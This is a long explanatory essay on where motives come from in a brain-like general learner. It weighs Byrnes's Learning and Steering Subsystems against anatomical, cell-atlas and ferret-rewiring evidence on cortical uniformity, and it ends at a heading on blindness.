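# Where values would come from in a brain-like general learner

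## The argument from a general learner to innate motives

The cortex is the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, and perception, planning and language all depend on it. Some neuroscientists and AI researchers think it is a general learning system that starts with no useful content and acquires it from experience. If they are right, an animal's first motives must come from somewhere else. The usual candidates are small, genetically specified circuits deep in the brain, in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Much of the recent writing on this neuroscience question comes from AI safety researchers, because anyone who built a similar machine would have to design its first motives.

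Squirrels and humans have broadly similar cortical tissue, yet a young squirrel comes to want to bury nuts and a young human comes to want other people's admiration. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, the researcher Adam Marblestone attributes the difference to the signals that train the tissue. A squirrel's brain makes acorns interesting, while a human's makes faces and voices interesting, so two similar learners end up with different skills and wants. Such signals have to reward intermediate goals, because a reward for survival or reproduction itself would come far too late to teach a young animal anything.

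### Brain parts and learning terms

The striatum, a group of structures below the cortex, receives input from most of the cortex and helps select actions. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, helps coordinate movement. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, controls breathing and heartbeat and has visual and motor circuits of its own. The hypothalamus, a small region just above the brainstem, regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and the release of hormones.

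Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, sorts these parts into two groups in the online series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). The Learning Subsystem consists of the cortex and striatum, which together make up about 80% of the human brain by volume, and the cerebellum, which makes up about 10%. Byrnes thinks all three start out useless to the animal. The Steering Subsystem is the rest of the brain, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes thinks it is mostly specified by the genome and active from birth.

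The terms for describing what passes between the two groups come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward. A *reward function* is the rule that turns the agent's situation into a reward signal, usually a single number. A *value function* is the agent's learned estimate of how much future reward a situation or plan will bring. V(s) estimates the average of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where s is the present situation, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. A *world model* is the agent's learned store of concepts and predictions about its surroundings.

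When a thirsty person walks to the fridge for juice, their world model includes the fact that there is juice on the second shelf, and their value function assigns the trip a high value. The reward comes when they drink the juice. Experience shaped the world model and the value function, and could have shaped them quite differently in someone who grew up without fridges, but it did not make drinking rewarding when one is thirsty. That reward comes from an *innate drive*, a genetically specified source of reward or aversion. In Byrnes's account, the innate drives together are the brain's reward function.

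### Four claims

With these terms the argument can be set out in four lines.

1. Every part of the cortex runs roughly the same learning algorithm.
2. The cortex learns from scratch: its outputs are useless to the animal at first and become useful only through learning within its lifetime.
3. A learner without content has no aims. It may come to predict what will happen, but prediction alone does not make one outcome better than another.
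4. So an animal's first motives come from innate circuits outside the cortex, and its later motives grow out of these.

Writers on the subject often confuse the first two claims, which Byrnes separates in the post *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2022, revised January 2026). Byrnes writes that the cortex could have 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts and still learn from scratch. The definition rules out only innate content that is already useful to the animal. It allows much else to be innate: rules for changing connections, rules for computing outputs, a large-scale wiring diagram, and settings such as the speed of learning, which may differ between areas and change with age. An artificial neural network with random starting weights also learns from scratch, because its first outputs are noise even if its architecture is very elaborate. So does the hippocampus,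 which stores memories of events, because a newborn has an innate capacity to remember but next to nothing to recall.

The argument for innate motives therefore does not need a uniform cortex. If visual cortex and language cortex turned out to learn by unrelated methods, the second, third and fourth claims would still stand. But uniformity does lend the second claim some support. Adult cortex handles vision, movement, speech and planning. If one algorithm runs throughout, something else has to explain that variety. Byrnes points to differences in input and training signals, just as one type of artificial network can learn to produce text, images or robot movements. Byrnes sees no way to make sense of a uniform cortex that does not learn from scratch, which seems a little too strong. Two networks can share an architecture and a learning rule but start with different weights, each already fitted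 to its job. Some researchers think evolution did something like this to the cortex, which they call evolutionary pretraining. Byrnes rejects the idea, but it is coherent, so uniformity makes learning from scratch more likely without proving it.

Byrnes supports the third claim with a thought experiment in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026). MuZero is a program from the AI company DeepMind that learns a model of a game and plans with it. If its reward function always returned zero, it would produce random outputs forever and never start fighting for justice. Byrnes also argues philosophically that a cortex without the Steering Subsystem could only build a world model, by predicting its sensory inputs, and that a world model is a body of "is" statements. Under Hume's law, no set of "is" statements entails an "ought", so nothing in the model would count as a goal. Byrnes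 accepts Hume's law but acknowledges that some people do not.

The MuZero case is persuasive for programs like MuZero, which have a separate place for reward that someone can leave empty. It is less persuasive for learners in general. Learning from scratch allows any innate learning rule, including one with a built-in preference, such as for novelty or for situations the learner can predict. A cortex with such a rule would start with no content but would already have aims. This is the weakest point in the argument, and whether anything in the brain works this way is an empirical question.

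The first three claims, if true, show that motives must start somewhere innate outside the cortex, but not that they start in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Jacob Cannell, whose version of the argument is older than Byrnes's, assigned the brain's starting values to the amygdala, a cluster of cells deep in the temporal lobe, and to the reward circuits connected with it. Byrnes considers much of the amygdala part of the learning system. Only anatomy and experiment can decide between these views. Byrnes relies on rodent studies in which researchers have found small groups of hypothalamic cells that drive aggression and others that drive parenting.

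The conclusion does not imply that every motive is innate. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* traces all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, "directly or indirectly" to the reward function, and many of those links are indirect. The desire to pay off a mortgage, for example, is presumably learned and has no dedicated circuit specified in the genome.

The conclusion doesn't favour nurture over nature either. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can innately recognise a good song but has no instructions for singing one. The bird tries out sounds, its brainstem rewards the better ones, and it eventually learns to sing like the rest of its species. Most people would rightly call the song instinctive, even though the bird had to learn it.

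### How the idea developed

The first claim is by far the oldest. The neocortex is the six-layered sheet that forms most of the human cortex. *Mapping the Matrix* (Douglas and Martin, 2007) traces the hypothesis that it repeats one basic circuit to the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal, a century earlier. The hypothesis's modern form comes from the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle, who lowered electrodes into the cortex of cats in the 1950s and found that cells in a vertical line tended to respond to the same kind of touch. In 1978 he extended this finding to the whole cortex, which he described as a set of similar modules that differ in what they are connected to (Haueis, 2016, *The life of the cortical column*). He wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex". The idea of a common function has outlasted the theory of columns.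 Most neuroscientists today, according to Haueis, would dispute that the cortex consists of uniform vertical bands of cells.

That was largely due to Jeff Hawkins, a computer entrepreneur turned brain theorist, who called the 1978 essay "the Rosetta stone of neuroscience" in his book *On Intelligence* (2004). Hawkins credited Mountcastle with the conclusion that all cortical regions perform a common algorithm. As Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* notes, Mountcastle had claimed only that they process information in a similar way, and the word "algorithm" is Hawkins's. The change matters because engineers can copy an algorithm. Hawkins's research group was later more guarded. Its paper *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure of the World* (2017) acknowledges that Mountcastle's hypothesis remains controversial, partly because nobody has identified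 the function a column performs.

*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015) has considerably influenced discussion among AI safety researchers. Cannell argued against evolved modularity, the view of the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby that the mind is a collection of special-purpose programs, each of which evolved for a task such as recognising faces or choosing a mate. Cannell proposed instead that all significant mental algorithms are learned, and that only the learning and reward machinery, a rough architecture and a small library of simple circuits are innate. Because that list includes reward, the proposal already contained something like the fourth claim. But when discussing AI, Cannell mostly emphasised experience, arguing that data is what matters in the end and that the natural way to get a benevolent machine is to educate it in well-chosen simulated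 worlds. Byrnes starts from nearly the same premises but puts far more weight on the reward function.

Byrnes published an early sketch, *Human instincts, symbol grounding, and the blank-slate neocortex*, in October 2019. In May 2020, Zhu's *How uniform is the neocortex?* reviewed the case for a single cortical algorithm and gave special weight to deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks. Zhu had once assumed that recognising an image, producing speech and judging a position in the board game Go were separate and perhaps arbitrarily complex abilities, but then one general method did well at all of them. Zhu took this as evidence that general learning algorithms exist, which makes it less surprising if the cortex contains one, but not as proof that brains use the same method.

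Marblestone approached the question through the training signals. In 2016 he proposed that evolution had equipped the brain with many specific cost functions, each of which might train a different part of the cortex. A cost function measures how badly a learner is doing, so it is like a reward function with the sign reversed. His proposal did not depend on a uniform cortex either. The same year, in *A lightly-edited email conversation*, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he stressed the diversity of the brain's computations and hoped they would form a list of reasonable length, not a single entry. The later essay in Asterisk adopts Byrnes's two subsystems and recommends them to neuroscientists, while acknowledging that the details of the theory are far from validated.

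Byrnes admits that it is hard to tell how many neuroscientists agree that the cortex learns from scratch. Randall O'Reilly, who builds computer models of the brain, has endorsed the idea. Cosmides, Tooby and Steven Pinker would almost certainly reject it, as would Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thought as a kind of probabilistic program. Byrnes suspects that most people in the field have never asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch. He cites two prominent 2019 papers, one by Blake Richards and colleagues and one by Tony Zador, that discuss learning and innateness without considering that the cortex and the brainstem might differ in this respect.

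### The resemblance to the triune brain

Dividing the brain into a learning cortex and fixed circuits beneath it may remind readers of the "lizard brain" of popular psychology. That idea comes from the neuroscientist Paul MacLean, who argued that the human forebrain preserves three stages of evolution: a reptilian part for basic behaviour, an early mammalian part (the limbic system) for emotion, and the neocortex for reason. MacLean thought of them as three connected computers, each with its own intelligence, memory and sense of time.

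Neurobiologists rejected this theory long ago, though it survives in introductory psychology textbooks, according to Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020) in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*. Steffen, Hedges and Matheson (2022) explain in *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* that evolution changed the proportions of basic brain regions that all vertebrates share, rather than adding new structures on top of old ones. An elephant's trunk is similarly a modified snout, not a new organ. MacLean classed the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, as reptilian, but they already existed in the earliest jawed fish, as Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* notes.

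Byrnes divides the brain by whether a circuit starts out with useful content, not by evolutionary age, so the evolutionary objection does not apply. Byrnes supposes that the first vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems. The division also groups brain regions differently from MacLean's layers. It puts the cortex together with the striatum, which MacLean placed in the reptilian part, and the hippocampus, which he placed in the limbic system.

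Steffen and colleagues also raise a stronger objection, that brain regions do not work independently and that no circuit is purely emotional or purely cognitive. The two-subsystem picture is compatible with most of this, since it depends on the parts constantly exchanging signals. But it requires the Steering Subsystem to be largely fixed, and the hypothalamus changes with experience. Byrnes mentions a mouse circuit that makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it has won. He answers that such a circuit is more like a counter than a learner, because it adjusts one quantity in a way the genome specified in advance.

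On the origin of values, Byrnes differs from MacLean most over the role of reason. In MacLean's triune theory, a rational cortex restrains the emotions below it. In Byrnes's account, the cortex can't do this because it has no aims of its own. A person who skips lunch to help a friend is acting on a wish that traces back to innate drives, just as hunger does, rather than using reason to overrule an animal urge.

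## Is the cortex built to one plan? Anatomy and cell types

If every part of the cortex runs roughly the same learning algorithm, samples of visual cortex and language cortex should contain the same kinds of cells in about the same arrangement, with similar connections between neighbouring cells. Any differences should be of degree, such as more cells or a thicker layer. Differences in long-distance wiring don't count against the hypothesis, which allows each area its own inputs and outputs.

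This prediction is loose, because two samples that look identical under a microscope could differ in their fine wiring, and samples that look rather different could still learn by the same rule. Anatomical evidence can make uniformity more or less likely, but only knowledge of the learning rule could prove or refute it.

Mountcastle based his case largely on what anatomists had seen in slices of brain. Almost everywhere in the neocortex, they find six layers and the same two broad kinds of neuron. Pyramidal cells excite other neurons and often send fibres to distant areas, while interneurons mostly inhibit their neighbours. Signals also follow a common route between the layers. In the textbook version, they arrive from the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, mainly in layer 4. They then pass up to layers 2 and 3 and down to layers 5 and 6, whose cells send signals out of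 the cortex. Mountcastle concluded that primates had acquired a larger cortex by adding copies of an existing module, without any fundamentally new kind of neuron. His smallest module was the minicolumn, a vertical chain of about a hundred neurons running through the layers.

Much of this was a matter of judgement, since anatomists can disagree about how similar two slices look. The number of neurons was easier to check.

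### Neurons under a square millimetre

In *The basic uniformity in structure of the neocortex*, Rockel, Hiorns and Powell (1980) counted the neurons in a strip 30 micrometres wide, through the full depth of the cortex, in six areas of the brain and in five species: mouse, rat, cat, monkey and human. They found about 110 neurons almost every time. Each strip lay under 750 square micrometres of surface, so this is about 147,000 neurons under a square millimetre. The exception was the primary visual cortex of primates, which had about two and a half times as many. Anatomists already knew that neurons lie closer together in visual cortex than in motor cortex, and further apart in larger brains. The counts could still match because the number of neurons under a patch of surface is their density multiplied by the thickness of the cortex, so a thin, dense area can hold as many as a thick, sparse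 one.

Many later researchers used a different method, the isotropic fractionator. They ground a piece of cortex into a liquid of free-floating cell nuclei, stained the nuclei, and counted the neurons' nuclei in a small sample. Because the mixture was even, they could scale up that count to get a total for the whole piece. Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues (2008) disputed the constant in *The basic nonuniformity of the cerebral cortex*. The online encyclopedia Citizendium puts the variation they found at about threefold among primates alone.

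Studies of other mammals found a wider gap. *The elephant brain in numbers* gives an average of 10,752 neurons under a square millimetre of elephant cortex, compared with 80,064 in humans and up to 122,998 in the squirrel monkey. The kudu, a large antelope, and the pig-tailed macaque each have about 400 million neurons in one cortical hemisphere. According to *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, these neurons are spread over 22,203 square millimetres in the kudu and 9,381 in the macaque, so the macaque has more than twice as many under each square millimetre.

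The neuron count also varies within a single brain. *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex* describes how Collins and colleagues flattened the cortex of galagos and baboons and cut it into pieces of roughly equal surface area before counting. They studied four primate species in all, and *Cell and neuron densities in the primary motor cortex of primates* reports that neurons were unevenly distributed in much the same pattern in every one, with the highest densities in primary visual cortex. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* found that the number of neurons under a given area of surface varies three- to fourfold across the human cortex.

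Mice don't fit the constant well either. *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex* found that, across 18 areas, an area's share of the neurons followed its volume closely, except in the visual areas, but followed its surface area only loosely (r² = 0.54). Rockel's constant requires density to fall as thickness rises. In most of the mouse cortex density hardly changes, so a thicker area has more neurons beneath each square millimetre. Density estimates vary a good deal between studies and areas, however. *Cell Densities in the Mouse Brain*, which screened 101 papers, gives a range from 48,000 neurons per cubic millimetre in orbital cortex, at the front, to 155,000 in visual cortex.

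In 2013, however, Carlo and Stevens repeated the count in five species and confirmed the constant reported in 1980. They used stereology, in which researchers count cells at systematically chosen points in a series of slices and correct for the geometry. *The elephant brain in numbers* objects that five species is a small sample.

Differences in sampling seem a more likely explanation for the disagreement than a faulty counting method. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* compared the fractionator with a stereological method in the primary visual cortex of chimpanzees and got matching results, provided the researchers could identify the area precisely. But Rockel's team took narrow strips from a few chosen areas, while the fractionator studies averaged over large pieces or whole hemispheres. Neither Rockel's team nor Carlo and Stevens included an elephant or an antelope.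 A rough constant may hold for some areas in some familiar laboratory animals, but it doesn't hold across mammalian cortex in general.

I doubt that would be a fair

 reason to reject uniformity, though. Engineers change the number of units in an artificial network all the time without touching its learning rule. The distribution of densities also looks continuous. *Ubiquitous lognormal distribution of neuron densities in mammalian cerebral cortex* (2023) examined cortical areas in seven species, including humans, and found that the logarithms of the densities roughly follow a bell curve. Curves like that are common when many small influences multiply together. They are not what one would expect if the cortex contained several unrelated kinds of tissue, although primary visual cortex does stand apart in primates.

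The shape of the neurons may matter more than their number. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* (2022) argues against a standard minicolumn partly because neurons differ in shape between areas. In macaques and marmosets, pyramidal cells in layer 3 of the primary visual cortex have small, simple dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its input. In visual areas further forward, the dendrites are larger, more branched and more densely covered in spines, the tiny knobs where most excitatory connections form. Cells there can therefore combine many more signals.

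### Ten computations

The best-known argument against uniformity is about the cortex's functions. In *The atoms of neural computation* (2014), Marcus, Marblestone and Dean asked whether the search for a single cortical circuit was misguided. Nearly four decades of work had produced no agreement on what the circuit was or what it computed, and they saw little evidence that a uniform design could explain language or abstract thought. They suggested that the cortex might contain many different building blocks, similar to a microprocessor's basic instructions.

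The companion document *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* lists ten candidate computations, including rapid object recognition in the visual system, working memory in the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain, and the sequencing of events in language and motor areas. It calls the list a preliminary guess, and the list doesn't rule out a single circuit performing all ten. Two of the computations, routing information and controlling signal strength, are each assigned to many cortical areas, which is consistent with a uniform cortex.

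Variable binding, or attaching arbitrary content to a role, is probably the hardest ability to account for if the cortex is uniform. Anyone who understands "the dog chased the cat" has put *dog* in the role of subject, and could just as easily have put *cat* there. Marcus and colleagues describe several ways neurons might do this. In one, activity in one patch of prefrontal cortex works like an address that determines which other patch the basal ganglia open or update, whatever that patch contains. In another, patterns of activity represent *subject* and *dog* as long lists of numbers, and fixed connections multiply the two into a pattern for the pair. The same connections would work for *cat*. It is unclear whether the brain has the precise wiring this needs.

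Marcus and colleagues also collected evidence from the tissue itself:

- About 75% of the interneurons in primary visual cortex contain the protein parvalbumin. In prefrontal cortex the largest group, about 45%, contains a different protein, calretinin.
- Pyramidal cells in prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many spines as those in primary visual areas.
- Motor cortex lacks a distinct layer 4. Its strongest local connections run down from layer 2 to layer 5, while sensory areas have prominent connections running upwards.
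- Most excitatory synapses in the cortex weaken briefly with repeated use, but some in frontal cortex strengthen, which may help to keep activity going after a stimulus has gone.

One of their arguments was that deep learning had made little progress in reasoning or in understanding natural language, which was a fair claim in 2014. Large language models now do both, and they consist mostly of one type of layer repeated many times. This removes one reason to think that a repetitive design could never be enough.

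Byrnes answered the list item by item in 2020. He supposed that the cortex builds many small models, each of which predicts whether other models or inputs will be active. Compatible models can combine, so a model of "purple" and a model of "jar" make a model of a purple jar. Working memory might then just be models that fade slowly after use. Areas other than the language and motor areas may also handle sequences, because people learn what a splash looks like as easily as what a still object looks like. Byrnes assigned much of decision-making to the basal ganglia, which lie outside the cortex.

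Byrnes's answer on variable binding is his least convincing. He suggested that "You jump" combines models of *you*, *jump*, *noun* and *verb* with a model of a simple sentence. This explains how familiar parts fit together, but the hard part is explaining how a role can accept almost any content, including a word learned a minute ago. He has since added a warning that he wrote the reply early in his study of neuroscience and that it contains mistakes.

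A more general answer, which does not depend on his sketch, is that the list describes what an adult cortex does, while the uniformity hypothesis is about how the cortex learns. A computation would count against uniformity only if the common rule could not learn it.

Marblestone has since moved towards Byrnes's view. In the Asterisk essay he described the structure of the neocortex as relatively simple and consistent. In a December 2025 conversation with Dwarkesh Patel (*Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*), he said the learning system has a "relatively repeating architecture". He also said every cortical area might be a general prediction engine, able to infer any part of its input from any other part.

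This is hard to reconcile with his earlier suggestion that different areas contain different building blocks, but the measurements of interneurons, spines and synapses do not depend on that suggestion. He still thinks little is known about the cortex, and told Patel that nobody knows what it is computing. He is now unsure whether the brain has special machinery for variable binding or whether something similar emerges through learning, and his hunch is that the brain is "not that symbolic". His support for the two subsystems doesn't commit him to the view that the cortex is uniform.

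### The cell atlases

Researchers long expected the cortex to contain a huge number of cell types. The retina has dozens of types of neuron, many with a specific job, and the neuroscientist Richard Masland estimated from his work there that the cortex might have as many as 1,000. Researchers could not check this properly while they had to classify cells by shape, a few proteins, connections and electrical behaviour.

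Newer methods classify cells by gene activity. Every neuron in an animal has essentially the same genes, but different neurons use different ones. Researchers isolate individual cells or their nuclei, read the RNA that the active genes have produced, and use a computer to group cells with similar profiles. They then measure RNA in intact slices of brain to find where each group lies. In 2023 several teams published atlases of the entire mouse brain made this way. *Scientists unveil complete cell map of a whole mammalian brain* (2023) describes one that covers more than 32 million cells.

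The atlases contain thousands of distinct cell types, and most of the variety lies outside the cortex. Chen and Macosko (2026) point out in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that diversity is greatest in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum (a group of structures near the striatum). Different parts of the cortex contain largely the same types, with modest local variations, and the same is true within the striatum, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, most small clusters of cells have types of their own.

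Chen and Macosko use Byrnes's two subsystems to explain the contrast. A learning system can grow by copying existing circuits, because its content comes from experience and the same hardware can store a face or a melody, but an innate system has to add a new circuit for each new problem. They compare the innate system to the part of a business program that handles tax codes, where programmers have to write every rule and exception separately.

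Marblestone gave Patel a reason why such circuits might need their own cell types. For two neurons to connect correctly without learning, something has to mark them as a match, most likely proteins on their surfaces. Cells with different proteins count as different types in the atlases. A learning network needs fewer of these labels because experience adjusts its connections later. Similarly, the code for an artificial network with eight layers is hardly longer than the code for one with three.

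### The two power laws

Chen and Macosko express the contrast as a pair of power laws. If N is the number of neurons in a region and T the number of cell types, a power law has the form

T = cNᵃ

where c and a are constants. Taking logarithms gives log T = log c + a log N, so on a graph with logarithmic axes the regions should lie along a straight line of slope a. In the learning subsystem a is well below 1. In the steering subsystem, according to Chen and Macosko, it is above 1.

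Suppose, for illustration, that the exponent were 0.2 for learning regions and 1.2 for steering regions. A learning region with ten times as many neurons as another would have about 1.6 times as many cell types (10^0.2 ≈ 1.6), while a steering region with ten times as many neurons as another would have about 16 times as many (10^1.2 ≈ 16).

An exponent above 1 is a surprisingly strong claim, because it means that larger regions have fewer neurons per type on average (N/T = N¹⁻ᵃ/c). If a steering region were a collection of small circuits, each with its own types and a similar number of cells, then doubling the number of circuits would double both N and T, and a would be exactly 1. Chen and Macosko's explanation doesn't depend on an exponent above 1, since separate circuits for separate problems would already produce a slope of 1, far steeper than the slope for the cortex.

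The word "scaling" can also mislead, because the graph compares regions of the mouse brain with one another and doesn't directly show how brains change as they evolve. The slope also depends on where anatomists draw the boundaries between regions. Merging two cortical areas doubles the number of neurons but adds almost no types, while merging two clusters in the hypothalamus increases both. The number of types also depends on how finely the computer divides the cells. These problems probably don't erase the large difference between cortex and hypothalamus, but they are a reason not to read much into the exact exponents.

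Chen and Macosko support the evolutionary claim with other evidence. They note that the human line's cortex doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's in only about six million years, largely because the cells that produce cortical neurons multiplied more. More rounds of cell division would require far less new genetic information than a large set of new circuits. Their account is close to Mountcastle's 1978 proposal, but with better evidence about the cells.

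Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for the idea of the subsystems and for help with the writing. Their interpretation is therefore not independent support for his theory, although the atlas data are independent of it.

### From cell types to algorithms

Similar cells can run different algorithms. A computer's memory and its arithmetic unit are both made of transistors but do different things because the transistors are wired differently. The cerebellum and the striatum also have few cell types for their size, yet their circuits differ greatly from those of the cortex. Having few cell types suggests that a structure repeats some circuit many times, but it doesn't show what the circuit does or whether its finest connections are the same throughout.

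Marcus and colleagues had anticipated this problem, proposing that cortical areas might share a standard scaffold but differ in what they called the "last mile" of wiring. Molecular tags would direct a cell in one area to connect with certain partners, while experience would adjust the connections of a similar cell in another area. The atlases make this somewhat less likely, since neurons with permanently different tags should show up as different types. But tags that guide growing connections might disappear once the connections have formed, and a survey of adult mice would miss them.

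The atlases are arguably better evidence for learning from scratch than for uniformity. With a limited set of labels, the genome can specify that one type of cortical cell should tend to connect with another, but it could not easily pick out one neuron among millions of the same type, which building in a detailed piece of knowledge might require. However, molecules whose concentration changes gradually across the brain can signal position to growing fibres. Marcus and colleagues note that such gradients, together with competition between fibres, can produce very precise maps.

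Having many cell types is weaker evidence of a reward function. The retina has dozens of types, and it processes images. Swallowing, one of Chen and Macosko's examples, depends on a brainstem circuit that activates dozens of muscles in the right order while taking account of breathing and of what is in the mouth and stomach. Such a circuit may well need specialised cells, but it need not reward or punish anything. The variety of cell types in the brainstem and hypothalamus is good evidence that many specialised innate circuits evolved there. Finding out how many of them supply motives requires experiments that switch particular groups of cells on and off. Some of these experiments have produced thirst or nausea-like behaviour in rodents.

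### When is a difference only a setting?

Supporters of uniformity usually describe the differences between cortical areas as settings, or hyperparameters, which in machine learning are quantities such as the number of layers or the learning rate. Chen and Macosko describe most of the variation between areas this way. But if every difference counts as a setting, no discovery could count against uniformity. For example, a switch that chooses between ten unrelated algorithms in a program is technically a setting, but nobody would say that the program runs one algorithm.

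Suppose an engineer has a complete simulation of visual cortex and wants to turn it into prefrontal cortex. If changing a few numbers is enough, and the shared rules still carry out most of the computation, the two areas run the same algorithm with different settings. They run different algorithms if the engineer has to write a new rule for how connections change or add a component that the visual simulation lacks.

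By this test, most of the known differences look like settings. The numbers of neurons and of spines per neuron clearly do. The strengthening of frontal synapses with use could also be a setting, although it sounds more fundamental, because standard models of synapses produce both strengthening and weakening from the same equations with different constants. The proportions of interneurons are probably settings too, as long as each type does the same job everywhere. Gene activity in the human cortex changes largely with distance, so neighbouring areas are the most alike, which also suggests gradual adjustment. However, Marcus and colleagues cite evidence that gene activity in the frontal lobe has become markedly more complex in humans than in other primates.

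Differences in local wiring are the strongest anatomical evidence against uniformity. In many theories of the cortex, the route signals take between layers is part of the algorithm, because different layers carry predictions, errors or commands. If motor cortex relies on downward connections where sensory cortex relies on upward ones, the two could have different circuits, or the same circuit with different connection strengths.

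Two cortical areas could compute quite different things and still be built to one plan. Marcus and colleagues mention models in which changing a circuit's settings switches it from approximately picking out its largest input to performing other operations. They also describe randomly wired networks that can carry out many tasks at once, because only the connections that read out the result have to differ between tasks.

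Uniformity would be false if two areas changed their connections by rules that differed in more than their constants. For example, one area might learn only from errors in its predictions and another only from reward. Uniformity would also be much harder to defend if learning in prefrontal cortex depended on a type of cell or connection that sensory areas lacked, such as one dedicated to variable binding. Nobody has yet worked out the full learning rule for even one area, so for now uniformity is the claim that an unknown rule is much the same everywhere. Until someone does, the most direct test is to give one area another's input, as experimenters did when they routed signals from ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex.

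## Does input decide what cortex does? Rewiring, blindness and injury

If the cortex is uniform, auditory cortex that receives signals from the eyes early enough in life should come to work like visual cortex. The neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and his colleagues began testing this in ferrets in the 1980s.

### Sending sight to the auditory cortex

Ferrets suit the experiment because they are born with very immature brains. Normally, fibres from the retina run to the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain, and to the visual part of the thalamus, which relays signals to the visual cortex. Signals from the ears go to the auditory part of the thalamus, which relays them to the auditory cortex. On the day after birth, the surgeons destroyed the superior colliculus and removed the auditory thalamus's input from the ears. *Experimentally Induced Retinal Projections to the Ferret Auditory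 Thalamus* (Angelucci, Clasca and colleagues, 1997) showed that retinal fibres then grew into the auditory thalamus and formed scattered clusters, each containing fibres from one eye.

The surgeons left the path from the auditory thalamus to the cortex alone, but its fibres now carried activity from the eyes. Sur recounts in *Cortical Development* (2015) that a map of visual space formed in the primary auditory cortex. This area normally maps the cochlea along one dimension, from low to high pitch, while visual space has two. The incoming fibres also spread and overlapped too widely to lay out such a map by themselves. Sur thinks the map formed because connections within the cortex that were active together grew stronger.

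Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, looked for a finer feature of visual cortex, the orientation map. Most cells in the primary visual cortex respond best to edges at one particular angle. Cells that prefer the same angle sit together in patches, and the preferred angle turns through its full range around points called pinwheels. The experimenters showed adult ferrets stripes at various angles and used a camera to record where the brain's surface darkened slightly, which indicates activity. All four rewired ferrets had an orientation map, with pinwheels, in their auditory cortex. In two normal ferrets, the same area gave no measurable response to the stripes.

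Recordings from 42 cells in rewired auditory cortex and 48 in normal visual cortex showed no significant difference in how sharply the cells preferred one angle or one direction of movement. But the map in rewired cortex was coarser, with larger patches and less regular spacing. To find out why, Sharma and colleagues injected a tracer that travels back along nerve fibres and labels the cells that connect to the injected spot.

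| | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinwheels per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | no visual map |
| Patches of labelled cells per injection | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Main direction of the connections | side to side | side to side | front to back |
| Regularity of their spacing | high | intermediate | low |

Visual activity had therefore greatly changed the wiring inside the auditory cortex, but had not turned it into a copy of visual cortex. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* overstates the result when it concludes that auditory cortex can become visual cortex just by receiving visual data. But the auditory tissue may not be responsible for all the differences, because the two areas never received quite the same input. Most of the retinal fibres that reach the rewired cortex's relay come from a different class of cell from those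 that supply normal visual cortex.

### Did the ferrets see with it?

An orientation map doesn't show what the animal perceives. Other brain areas normally receive signals about sound from the auditory cortex, so a rewired ferret might have perceived a flash of light as a sound. Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested this in 2000. They rewired only one hemisphere and trained the ferrets to respond differently to sounds and lights. When they showed a light in the part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway covered, the ferrets gave the response they had learned for lights.

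The experimenters then destroyed parts of the brain to find out which pathway the ferrets were using. Removing the visual thalamus on the rewired side made little difference. Removing the rewired auditory cortex abolished the response to light but left the response to sound intact, presumably because the other hemisphere could still process sound. The ferrets could also distinguish stripes of different widths using the rewired pathway, although their acuity was below normal.

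Sur suggests that everything downstream of the auditory thalamus in that hemisphere may have become visual. More important for cortical uniformity, the Pallas lab concludes that circuits in different cortical areas are very similar and work with whatever input is available. Yuting Mao, a member of the lab, later found that the new input impaired what remained of hearing in the rewired cortex.

In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) interpret the ferret results more modestly. They argue that an area has taken on a new function only if it receives a new kind of input, it performs a computation that it does not perform in normal animals, and the animal uses the result. They grant that the ferrets had new input and new responses. But the behavioural test mostly required the animals to detect a light, which any sensory area might be able to do, and nothing showed that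 they used the orientation map. Makin and Krakauer conclude that auditory cortex already had a general ability to process sensory signals and applied it to a new source. Sur's group had proposed much the same in its original report.

Some evidence from normal animals supports them. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* reports that some neurons there respond to visual stimuli, and that some of these neurons also respond to sound. These responses were apparently too weak or scattered for the camera to detect in Sharma and colleagues' two normal ferrets, so the organised map was new even if visual input was not. Telling stripe widths apart also seems to require more than detection, although it doesn't require a map of angles.

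Whichever reading is right, the ferret experiments are evidence for uniformity. If auditory and visual cortex perform the same basic operations on any input, Mountcastle's hypothesis holds for those two areas, but it may not hold for the rest of the cortex. Makin and Krakauer point out that nobody knows what would have happened if the visual fibres had gone to prefrontal cortex, which lacks much of the structure that sensory areas share. That experiment would be a much harder test of the hypothesis.

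### Braille and language in people born blind

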